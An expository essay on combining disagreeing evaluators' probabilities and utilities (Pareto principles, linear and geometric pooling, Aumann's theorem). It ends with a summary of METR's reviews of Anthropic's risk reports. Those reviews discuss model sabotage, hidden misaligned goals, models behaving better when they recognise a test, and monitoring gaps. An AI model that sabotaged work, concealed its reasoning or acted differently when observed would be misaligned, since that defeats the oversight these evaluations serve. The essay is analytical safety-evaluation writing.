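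Critch also notes that a policy serving one party and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't identify a fair starting point or ensure that both parties do better than they would alone. Critch adds that parties may misreport their beliefs or values to gain influence.

An observer acting for the public has less reason to accept these bets. If the safeguards fail, users may be harmed, and how much their injuries count shouldn't depend on which evaluator made the better forecast.

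### A compromise between unanimity and dominance

One could give the parties' expected utilities some influence without letting them decide everything. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, start from the Pareto principle and state-by-state dominance, which requires the observer to prefer one act to another if the observer considers its result at least as good in every state. The two principles conflict in the duel, because both men want to fight, but an observer who gives them equal weight thinks that, whoever wins, the result will be worse than if they had not fought.

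Ceron and Vergopoulos require the observer to follow the two principles only when they agree. Given some further standard axioms, the observer's score for an act must then be

γ × (weighted average of the parties' expected utilities) + (1 − γ) × (the observer's own expected utility)

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is above 0, the observer's own utilities must be the same weighted average of the parties' utilities. The observer's probabilities can be anything.

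In the release example, the first part is 0.25. If the observer's own probability of failure is 0.35, the second part is about −0.31. The observer therefore prefers release if γ is greater than 5/9. If γ were 1/2, the evaluators' weights after a failure would be about 1 to 2, much less extreme than 1 to 6.

Ceron and Vergopoulos don't take sides between the two principles. They compare the duel with a second case, where they think following dominance may seem as counter-intuitive as allowing the duel. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever of them scores higher on the next school test. Each child's utility is the number of years they spend at university. Both are pessimistic and put their own chance of scoring higher at 1/3, so each expects about 2.7 years from the contest and prefers the guaranteed three. An observer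 who adds up utilities prefers the contest, because it always provides eight years in total instead of six.

If each duellist gives himself an 85% chance of winning, an observer with γ between 3/4 and 20/21 will reject the duel and pay for both degrees. These choices match many people's intuitions, but the children's case is weak evidence for respecting unanimity. The children's beliefs contradict each other, since one of them must do better in the test. The equal option may appeal to us just because it is fair, and it would still be fair if both children were optimistic and wanted the contest. Ceron and Vergopoulos say that their rule allows for considerations of fairness.

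The compromise also doesn't fully satisfy either principle. When the utilities are diverse enough, the observer can respect every unanimous preference only if γ is 1, or if the observer and every party with any weight have the same probabilities. State-by-state dominance holds in full only if γ is 0, or if all parties with any weight agree on the probabilities. The axioms don't determine γ, so someone still has to decide how much to defer to the parties.

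### Keeping a range of probabilities

All the methods so far assume that each party has exact probabilities. Many parties don't, and the observer may not need them either. A belief set is a range of probabilities that someone considers plausible and has no basis for narrowing.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the European Commission evaluating a climate policy. The French government puts the probability of at least 4°C of warming under this policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. A government *unambiguously* prefers one policy to another if the first has the higher expected utility at every probability in the government's range. If the policy with the higher expected utility changes within the range, the government has no unambiguous preference.

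Danan and colleagues first apply the Pareto principle to unambiguous preferences. If the parties' utilities are diverse enough, the observer's utilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The observer may use only probabilities that every party with a positive weight considers plausible, so the Commission's probabilities must stay between 40% and 50%.

This solution keeps every unambiguous agreement without a dictator, but it makes the Commission more confident than either government. That is reasonable if each government has ruled out only what its own evidence excludes, because the overlap then reflects both governments' evidence. It is less reasonable if one of them is overconfident. Danan and colleagues point out that a party with a single probability forces its certitude on everyone else. For example, if the French government insisted on exactly 45%, the Commission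 would have to use 45% as well, or give France no weight.

If the ranges don't overlap, at least one party must have no weight. The two evaluators give single probabilities, 0.1 and 0.6, so the observer would again have to copy one of them.

Danan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker rule, common-taste Pareto. It applies only to choices where all parties value the possible results alike, apart from the zero and unit of their scales. For example, suppose every result is either a successful release or holding back, and the acts differ only in the conditions under which each result occurs. Both evaluators prefer a successful release, so if they prefer the same act, they must both think it more likely to lead to one. They would still agree if each took the other's probabilities into account.

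Under this rule, the observer's utilities are again a weighted sum of the parties', but the observer may use any probabilities that are weighted averages of ones the parties consider plausible. The Commission could use anything from 10% to 60%, even if the French range narrowed to 10–30%. In the release example, the observer can use any part of the range from 0.1 to 0.6, including a single number.

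Common-taste Pareto doesn't require the observer to release the model. The evaluators rank the three possible results in the same order, but they disagree about how much worse a failure is than holding back, so the rule doesn't cover their agreement. Using a belief set this wide therefore also means giving up some unanimity.

With a range, the observer can choose in at least two ways. One is to prefer an act only if it is better throughout the range, as in Brunnermeier and colleagues' first criterion. With the average utilities, this rule ranks neither release nor holding back above the other. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that the framework of Brunnermeier and colleagues is a special case of the one Danan and colleagues use.

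The other way is to judge each act by its worst case. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) assume that each party has exact probabilities, and that the group responds to their disagreement by using a set of probabilities and ranking acts by their lowest expected utility across that set. They prove that two Pareto-type conditions hold exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted average of the parties' utilities and its set contains only weighted averages of their probabilities. Ceron and Vergopoulos say these conditions apply only to acts on which the parties share beliefs or tastes.

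If the observer keeps the whole range, the worst case is −1.25 for release and 0 for holding back, so the observer holds the model back, although both evaluators prefer release. For this choice, the observer behaves as if failure had a probability of 0.6. But if the observer could win a benefit worth 1 when the safeguards fail, the worst case would be a 0.1 chance of winning. If the observer won the benefit when the safeguards work, the worst case would be a 0.4 chance. The observer would therefore prefer a wheel with a 0.45 chance of winning the same benefit to either bet. This would be inconsistent for anyone with a single probability of failure, because at least one of the two bets would then have a chance of 0.5 or more.

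### Limits on belief sets

The overlapping ranges in the climate example suggest that parties with similar beliefs can avoid the impossibility. Nakamura showed in 2025 that this depends on treating every probability in a range as equally plausible.

In his model, each party assigns every probability a penalty, which is 0 for the most plausible ones and higher for less plausible ones. An implausible probability can block a preference only if the preferred act does worse than the alternative under that probability, by more than the penalty. For example, if the probability of failure is 0.3, Evaluator 1's expected utility for release is −0.8. If Evaluator 1's penalty for 0.3 is 1, a loss of 0.8 is too small to block the preference for release.

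Nakamura proves that if the parties' utilities are diverse enough and the observer respects every unanimous preference, the observer's penalty for each probability must be at least as large as each party's penalty multiplied by that party's weight. Suppose Evaluator 1 considers 0.10 most plausible, Evaluator 2 considers 0.11 most plausible, and each penalises every other probability, however slightly. Every probability is then penalised by at least one of them, so if both have positive weights, the observer must penalise every probability too. But everyone in the model, including the observer, must consider some probability most plausible and give it no penalty, so one evaluator must have no weight.

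The impossibility still holds unless the parties share a most plausible probability, no matter how similar their views are otherwise. Nakamura notes that a similar condition appears in earlier work on markets, where it determines whether people can reach an efficient allocation without betting against each other.

The theorem is less worrying if the observer can tolerate small violations. Suppose the observer uses a probability of 0.105 and the average utilities, and no result is worse than a failure or better than a successful release. The observer can then contradict the evaluators' shared preferences only when the two acts are within about 0.04 of each other on the observer's scale. Ignoring an evaluator would be a drastic way to remove such small conflicts. The model also has a drawback because its graded preferences can be intransitive. Someone may prefer a first act to a second and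 the second to a third without preferring the first to the third.

Belief sets also create a new kind of spurious unanimity, even among people whose ranges are identical. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura consider what an observer should infer when people decline to judge. They study a principle they call Pareto\*, under which the observer must not consider one act at least as good as another if no party does.

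In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are deciding whether to replace the status quo with a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In state B, it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the probability of state A is between 20% and 80%.

Ann can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 80% her expected utility from the reform is 10. Bob can't either, because his is also 10 at 20%. Under Pareto\*, the observer must not say it either. Yet in either state one of them loses 70 from the reform and the other gains only 30, so with equal weights the status quo is clearly better. Ann and Bob reach the same conclusion only because each relies on a different end of the range they share.

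Kurata and Nakamura prove that if utilities are diverse enough, an observer who satisfies Pareto\* must either give weight only to the utilities of parties who all assign the same single probability to each event, or copy the utilities of one party. The observer therefore can't combine the utilities of parties whose probabilities are ranges, even if those ranges are identical.

They propose limiting this principle to cases of common taste as well. However we pick one plausible belief from each party, the observer's set must then contain some weighted average of those beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both value the reform at 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth adopting only if state A has a probability of at least 70%. Ann's range is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Common-taste Pareto would still let the observer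 use a probability of 80% alone and adopt the reform. The new principle prevents this, because the observer's set must also include an average of Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%. If all parties have the same range, the two common-taste principles together require the observer to use exactly that range.

### Indecision, extreme opinions and false precision

An observer who reports only the average probability of failure, 0.35, and the expected utility of release, −0.31, makes the case against release look more settled than it is. The range shows that the expected utility could be anywhere from −1.25 to 0.625, and that release is better if the probability of failure is below about 0.27. If there is time for more tests, the observer knows that the tests need to establish whether the probability is below that threshold.

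If there isn't time, the model will still either be released or held back, even if the observer can't rank the options. If the observer holds the model back unless release is better throughout the range, the result is the same as under the worst-case rule, because holding back is worth 0 at every probability. If a developer may instead release a model unless the regulator can show that holding back is better throughout the range, the model is released. A rule that seems neutral can therefore leave the decision to whoever chose the default.

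Worst-case choice avoids indecision but can give a single party a veto. Suppose ten evaluators all put the utility of failure at −2.75. Nine put its probability at 1% and one puts it at 30%. Release has an expected utility of about 0.85 at the average probability of 3.9%, but about −0.13 at the worst-case probability of 30%, so under worst-case choice the observer holds the model back. The tenth evaluator may have noticed something the others missed, been careless, or exaggerated to stop the release. The overlap rule instead encourages evaluators to report narrow ranges, since it gives more power to whoever reports the narrowest one.

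The observer doesn't have to include every opinion. Under common-taste Pareto, the observer could use 3.9% alone or a range from 1% to 5%. The principle that Kurata and Nakamura add would also allow either choice, because each of the ten evaluators has only one probability. But an observer who leaves out the 30% estimate needs a reason to distrust it, and these theorems don't provide one.

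## Combining the probabilities: averages, new evidence and private information

An observer who wants a single probability of failure needs a rule for combining the evaluators' 0.1 and 0.6. Restricted Pareto leads to a weighted average, and most of the examples so far have used equal weights. But averaging handles new evidence inconsistently, and it can fail to reflect evidence the evaluators already have.

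### Linear and geometric pooling

Forecasters sometimes use medians, or weights that reflect track records, but most of the theory concerns two other rules. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, define them as follows:

- Linear pooling: p₀(E) = w₁p₁(E) + … + wₙpₙ(E), for every event E
- Geometric pooling: p₀(s) = c × p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ, for every state s

In both rules, the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. The number c rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the states add up to 1.

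For two evaluators with equal weights, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of their probabilities. This gives √(0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.245 for failure and √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 for success. Dividing each by their total, 0.845, gives a 0.29 probability of failure, compared with 0.35 under linear pooling. An observer who used 0.29 with the average utilities would still hold the model back, but only narrowly, since release would score −0.09 instead of −0.31.

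If all parties give every state the same probability, both rules return those probabilities. The rules come apart when the parties agree about some events and not others. Suppose two other evaluators both put the probability of failure at 0.6. One expects users to trick the model, and the other expects someone to steal it:

| | Failure through trickery | Failure through theft | Safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
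| First evaluator | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Second evaluator | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Linear pooling | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Linear pooling keeps the agreed 0.6 probability of failure. Geometric pooling lowers it to 0.47, so the observer thinks the safeguards will probably work, although both evaluators think they probably won't. Geometric pooling would also have given 0.6 if the observer had treated the two kinds of failure as one state, so whoever lists the states can influence the result.

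Linear pooling cannot be manipulated in this way. Dietrich and List cite a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, when there are more than two states, linear pooling is the only rule that keeps probabilities that all members share and makes the group's probability for each event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

Linear pooling can also lose the evaluators' agreement that two events are independent. In the data-centre example, each evaluator considered a strike exactly as likely as a safeguard failure. Suppose each also thinks the two events are independent. Their probabilities that both happen are 0.01 and 0.36, which average 0.185. If the events were independent at the average probability of 0.35, the probability of both would be about 0.12. The observer therefore treats a strike as a sign that the safeguards will fail, though neither evaluator does. Geometric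 pooling keeps the events independent here, but Dietrich and List note that it doesn't always do so.

Geometric pooling also gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain. If Evaluator 1 lowered its probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.0001, the average would be 0.30 but the geometric pool would be about 0.01. If Evaluator 1 lowered it to zero, the pool would be zero whatever Evaluator 2 thought.

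### When a warning arrives

Suppose a test now gives a warning, and both evaluators agree that this warning is four times as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will work. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. The warning multiplies each evaluator's odds by four, so Evaluator 1's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9 and Evaluator 2's from 3/2 to 6.

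| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Linear pooling, then updating | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Updating, then linear pooling | | 0.58 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 0.29 | 0.62 |

With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the evaluators update on the evidence before or after their probabilities are pooled. Geometric pooling gives the same result in either order, because multiplying both evaluators' odds by four also multiplies the geometric mean of those odds by four. Statisticians call this insensitivity to order external Bayesianity.

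Without it, someone who controls when the evidence comes out can influence the result. A critic of the release who knew about the warning would want to reveal it after the observer had averaged the probabilities, while the developer would want to reveal it before. Raiffa also gave examples in which people gain by withholding information.

The gap between 0.58 and 0.68 is reasonable, however, if the observer's average expresses uncertainty about which evaluator is right. Evaluator 2 predicted failure, so it also gave the warning a higher probability than Evaluator 1 did, by a ratio of 2.8 to 1.3. The warning is therefore evidence in favour of Evaluator 2. Changing the weights from equal to 1.3 for Evaluator 1 and 2.8 for Evaluator 2, and then averaging the updated probabilities, gives 0.68, the same as updating the average. Critch's machine shifts weight in the same way, but it also gives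 the better predictor's values more influence, whereas here the shift affects only the probabilities.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that pooling and updating should not have to give the same result in either order when people start from different probabilities, and proposes a weaker condition that linear pooling can meet. An observer who changes the weights needs the evaluators' earlier probabilities, because their current ones, 0.31 and 0.86, don't show how well each evaluator predicted the warning.

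Geometric pooling needs no such record, but its result is harder to interpret. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart find conditions under which the result matches the conclusion of an observer who treats the evaluators' probabilities as evidence and updates on them by Bayes' rule, but they describe these conditions as restrictive.

### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks what a group must do if it is to reason like one rational person over time. Such a group maximises expected utility. It also updates by Bayes' rule, so that when all members learn the same thing, the group's new preferences are its old preferences conditional on what they learned. Dietrich adds two conditions:

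- Minimal Pareto: if all members have the same probabilities for every event, and all are indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
- Continuity: the group's preferences don't jump when the members' preferences change gradually.

A group meets all these requirements if and only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by geometric pooling. The theorem uses Anscombe and Aumann's framework with finitely many states and outcomes. It assumes that there is at least one state that no member rules out, and that the number of states is not two. In the basic version, the members' values stay fixed while their beliefs can vary freely. If values can vary too, the weights may depend on values but still not on beliefs.

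The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning changes the members' beliefs but not their values, and under Bayes' rule the same must hold for the group. One can get from any set of beliefs to any other through a chain of updates, some of them in reverse. The group's utilities therefore can't depend on the members' beliefs.
2. Now suppose the members share all their probabilities. Minimal Pareto applies, and Harsanyi's theorem makes the group's utility a weighted sum of theirs. By step 1, the same sum must hold when their beliefs differ.
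3. Take two states, s and t, and let everyone learn that one of them is the true state. This changes nobody's odds between s and t, and it leaves no other uncertainty. The group's odds between s and t must therefore depend only on the members' odds between them.
4. Add a third state, v. The odds of s against v equal the odds of s against t multiplied by the odds of t against v. The formula that turns the members' odds into the group's odds must respect this multiplication, and the only continuous formulas that do so multiply powers of the members' odds.
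5. By minimal Pareto, the group adopts any probabilities that all members share, so the powers must add up to 1. Continuity rules out negative powers.

Step 4 needs a third state, and with only two, averaging can satisfy the conditions too. The release example has two states if they specify only whether the safeguards fail, but then the warning is not an event. If the states also specify whether the warning appears, there are four of them and the theorem applies.

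Dietrich uses a version of the duel to show that the order of pooling and updating can change a decision. One of the men may have a superior weapon, and a group that averages the men's utilities and probabilities initially prefers no duel. Everyone then learns that he doesn't have the weapon. If the group updates its averaged probabilities, the duel has an expected utility of 0.08, so the group should now want it. If the men update first and the group then averages their probabilities, the expected utility is −0.19, so the group still shouldn't want it. Geometric pooling gives 0.01 in either order.

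Minimal Pareto is weaker than restricted Pareto, which applies whenever the members agree about the events that matter to the two acts. Dietrich chose the weaker principle because people can agree about one event while disagreeing about everything that led them to that view. Two groups might both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because it thinks the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, and the other because it thinks they predicted no harm and were wrong.

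A group can't easily satisfy both restricted Pareto and Bayesian updating. Restricted Pareto requires linear pooling, while Bayesian updating requires geometric pooling under the conditions of Dietrich's theorem. In the example with trickery and theft, linear pooling gives a probability of failure of 0.6 and geometric pooling gives 0.47. Dietrich conjectures that a group could meet both requirements only by giving one member's probabilities all the weight, which would make that member a probability dictator.

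### Mongin's urn

When the evaluators all give the same probabilities, both pooling rules return those probabilities. Mongin describes a case in which this is a mistake.

An urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Neither sees the other's ball, and an observer sees neither ball. All three know the proportions and the procedure. The observer then asks each person privately whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

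Suppose a tenth of the balls are white. Someone who draws a black ball thinks the other person probably did too, and puts the probability of an even number of white balls at 0.9. Someone who draws a white ball thinks it is probably the only one, and puts the probability at 0.1. If both people say 0.1, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is two, which is even. Any average of their probabilities is 0.1, although the observer can work out that the number is certain to be even.

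Mongin uses the urn against his own tentative principle, which counts only agreements that rest on the same rankings of probabilities and results. He proves that an observer who follows this principle and maximises expected utility must also accept every unanimous judgement that an event is more likely than not:

1. Suppose the principle applies to at least one pair of acts. Then there are two results, c and c′, that all parties rank in the same order, with c above c′. Everyone agrees on the reasons for preferring c for certain to c′ for certain, so the observer must prefer c too.
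2. We can therefore set the utility of c at 1 and that of c′ at 0 for all the parties and for the observer.
3. An act that gives c if event E happens and c′ otherwise now has an expected utility equal to the probability of E.
4. If all parties think E more likely than not, they all prefer this bet on E to the opposite bet, and for the same reasons. The observer must share the preference, and so must also think E more likely than not.

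In the urn example, both people would rather bet on an odd number, and they agree on the prize and the probabilities. Under the principle, the observer would have to make that bet and would be certain to lose.

### Two reports of 0.4

Private evidence can also mislead an observer in less contrived cases. Suppose two evaluators both start with a probability of 0.1 that the safeguards will fail. Each then runs a test and gets a result that is six times as likely if the safeguards will fail as if they will work (a likelihood ratio of six). Each evaluator's odds of failure rise from 1/9 to 6/9, so each reports a probability of 0.4.

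If the two tests are independent given whether the safeguards will fail, their likelihood ratios multiply. The combined odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, which is a probability of 0.8. But if both evaluators looked at the same test result, it counts only once and the probability is 0.4.

The evidence may also overlap in part. Suppose each ratio of six comes from a shared finding with a ratio of two and a separate finding with a ratio of three. The combined ratio is then 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, and the probability is 0.67. The last column below assumes that both evaluators put the utility of failure at −0.5:

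| What the evaluators saw | Reported probabilities | Probability on all the evidence | Expected utility of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Partly the same evidence | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Independent evidence | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.80 | −0.2 |

In all three cases, the evaluators agree on the probability, the utilities and the recommendation to release, so even restricted Pareto would require the observer to accept that recommendation. But if their evidence is independent, release is worse than holding back, and both evaluators would conclude this if they saw each other's results.

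The two reports are the same in all three cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in every case. Dietrich and List therefore consider geometric pooling suitable when the parties have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, but recommend multiplicative pooling when each party's information is private. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the parties' probabilities instead of averaging them, and adjusts for what they knew at the start.

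If the evaluators share a starting point, the observer should multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds, which gives 2/3 × 2/3 ÷ 1/9 = 4, as before. Without the division, the observer would get odds of 4/9, or a probability of 0.31. This is lower than either report because omitting the division amounts to assuming a starting probability of 0.5, which makes a report of 0.4 count as evidence that the safeguards will work.

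The same problem arises when the reports come from AI systems. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), studies that combine language models' answers mainly compare voting with forms of averaging and usually don't model how the reports depend on one another.

### Complementary ignorance

In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) use the term "complementary ignorance" for cases where people agree only because each lacks information that the other has. In their example, someone draws a card from a deck with a single Joker. The card has about a 2% chance of being the Joker, a 49% chance of being red and a 49% chance of being black. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. Each now gives the Joker a probability of about 4%.

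Alice and Bob will share any winnings, and both would rather bet on an ordinary card than on the Joker. They agree about the only probability that matters, so restricted Pareto requires the observer to share their preference. Linear pooling also gives the Joker a 4% probability, but a card that is neither black nor red must be the Joker.

A defender of linear pooling could reply that one should average the probabilities people had before receiving private information, and then update. Mongin and Pivato answer that an observer who can work out what Alice and Bob learned already knows that the card is the Joker, so the averaging is unnecessary. They also doubt that one can limit the rule to initial probabilities, because convention partly determines which probabilities count as initial, and the beliefs that matter to public decisions nearly always reflect earlier information.

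Geometric pooling gets this case right. Alice gives black cards zero probability and Bob gives red cards zero probability, so only the Joker remains after multiplying. Geometric pooling can also recover the 0.8 in the example with two tests, if the states are detailed enough. Suppose each test gives a warning with probability 0.6 if the safeguards will fail and 0.1 if they will work. Evaluator 1 has seen only its own warning and gives failure a probability of 0.4. It therefore gives a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the state in which both tests gave warnings and the safeguards will fail, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the state in which both gave warnings and they will work. Evaluator 2 gives these states the same probabilities. Each evaluator has ruled out every state in which its own test gave no warning, so only these two states remain after pooling, with odds of 4 to 1 for failure, or a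 probability of 0.8.

This works because the evaluators started with the same probabilities. It also requires them to report a probability for every combination of test results, which would reveal what each of them saw. An observer with only the two figures of 0.4 can't do the calculation.

Pivato and Tchouante avoid the problem by limiting their main Pareto principle to bets on events such as the tenth decimal digit of tomorrow's rainfall. Ordinary private information hardly changes the probabilities of these events. Someone who learns that a storm is coming will expect more rain but still give each possible tenth digit a probability of about 10%. Such information therefore can't create a misleading agreement like Alice and Bob's.

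This principle determines only how the parties' utilities combine, provided that all parties rank at least two lotteries the same way. Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate principle for the observer's probabilities, which covers acts with only two possible results that everyone ranks alike. When everyone maximises expected utility, this principle requires a weighted average of the parties' probabilities, so the observer's probability would have to be 0.4 in the example with two tests. But one can accept the first principle without the second.

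The first principle alone leaves the observer very free to choose probabilities. Even if the evaluators had shared all their evidence and agreed on a probability of 0.8, the observer could still use 0.01. Mongin and Pivato accept that their own proposal also leaves the observer's probabilities unconnected to the parties'. They say the proposal doesn't fully solve the problem but at least doesn't give a wrong answer.

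### Exchanging conclusions and exchanging evidence

If the two people in the urn example hear each other's answers, each can work out that the other drew a white ball, and both change their minds. Mongin connects this to a theorem about when people can keep disagreeing.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know these probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

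The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between Evaluator 1 and Evaluator 2, which is compatible with several things Evaluator 1 might have seen. In each of these cases, Evaluator 1 would report the same probability, q₁, since otherwise the report would not be common knowledge. The probability of failure given only the common knowledge is an average over these cases, so it is q₁ too. By the same argument for Evaluator 2, it is also q₂. Therefore q₁ = q₂.

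Two people with the same prior can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states, and an event occurs in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is among the first two or the last two. Bob learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ann gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's probability. But Bob thinks the state might be 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know his. If Bob then announces 1/3, Ann can rule out state 4, and she replies that her probability is still 1/2. In state 3 she would have said 0, so Bob rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

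Real evaluators are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies assumptions that the proof uses but the theorem's statement omits. One is that it is common knowledge that the two people started with the same probabilities and that both update by Bayes' rule. Aumann observes that people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree. This could be evidence that they started from different probabilities, but he thinks they may also suspect each other of systematic bias.

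The theorem also guarantees only that the two probabilities will be equal, not that they will reflect all the evidence. Suppose that half the balls in Mongin's urn are white. Whatever colour each person draws, both put the probability of an even number at 1/2. They can repeat this figure to each other indefinitely without learning anything. If they told each other which colour they had drawn, both would know whether the number was even.

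A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people toss the same coin separately and initially consider every possible bias equally likely. One sees three heads and a tail, and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other reports 1/3, which could result from a single tail or from one head and three tails. Their combined tosses support a probability of 4/7 if the second person saw a single tail, and 1/2 if they saw one head and three tails. The first person could find out which by asking what the second person's tosses were.

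Sharing evidence would therefore prevent the errors in all these examples. The two evaluators who reported 0.4 would learn whether they had run separate tests or read the same result, and could count each finding once. Alice and Bob would know that the card was the Joker.

It would not remove disagreements that existed before any evidence arrived. Evaluator 1 and Evaluator 2 both saw the warning and agreed about its strength, yet their probabilities afterwards were 0.31 and 0.86. The odds Evaluator 2 assigned to failure were 13.5 times Evaluator 1's both before and after the warning. More shared evidence could bring both close to certainty, but that ratio will not change as long as they agree about how strong the evidence is. Aumann remarks that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are innate. An observer who must act before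 the evidence becomes overwhelming still has to decide how much weight to give each evaluator's initial probability.

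## Safety evaluations that reach the same verdict on different grounds

An evaluator who reports a probability usually gives grounds for it. Grounds are the intermediate judgements that support a verdict, for example that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that its safeguards would hold. Evaluators can agree on the verdict but disagree about the grounds.

Some of the best-documented examples come from METR, which tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. METR reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at least five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but disputed part of the argument or a related conclusion.

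### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put this risk at very low but not fully negligible. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, they had three main grounds:

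- Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought the model might have bad motives that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. But it considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, and thought Opus 4 was too limited for such motives to create much risk.

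Anthropic first reported that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Such pressure can make that text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This weakened one of the grounds for the verdict, but both organisations still concluded that the risk was low.

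In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible. A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that its developer didn't intend. METR mainly doubted Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its verdict because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

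The next review, in May, covered the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research and development. Anthropic called the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, indicated that the model couldn't do so. Both organisations based their verdict on the model's limited capability, but had different evidence for it.

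Anthropic published a longer report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued in the report that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also argued that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that was already known or that appeared only in some contexts.

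Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

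In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and the two organisations may have disagreed about that.

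The evidence available to METR varied a great deal between reviews:

| Review | Anthropic's claim | Nonpublic evidence METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage | Full report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist and other questions, an interview with one employee |
| METR (2026), March | Very low risk from misaligned actions | Report with five passages missing from the public version, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions |
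| METR, May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Additional material, some of it from an earlier review |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only |
| METR, November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Private version of the report and extensive other data |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the grounds for METR's conclusions. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

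The agreement still isn't spurious in Mongin's sense, which requires conflicting reasons. The reasons behind the October 2026 verdicts would have conflicted if, for example, Anthropic had thought its models very capable but well controlled, and METR had thought them badly controlled but harmless. But limited capability was METR's main reason and part of Anthropic's case, though the overlap may not be complete because Anthropic's claim was specifically about what models can do covertly. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't shown its other grounds to be true, which is different from believing them false.

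### Opposite grounds and the same probability

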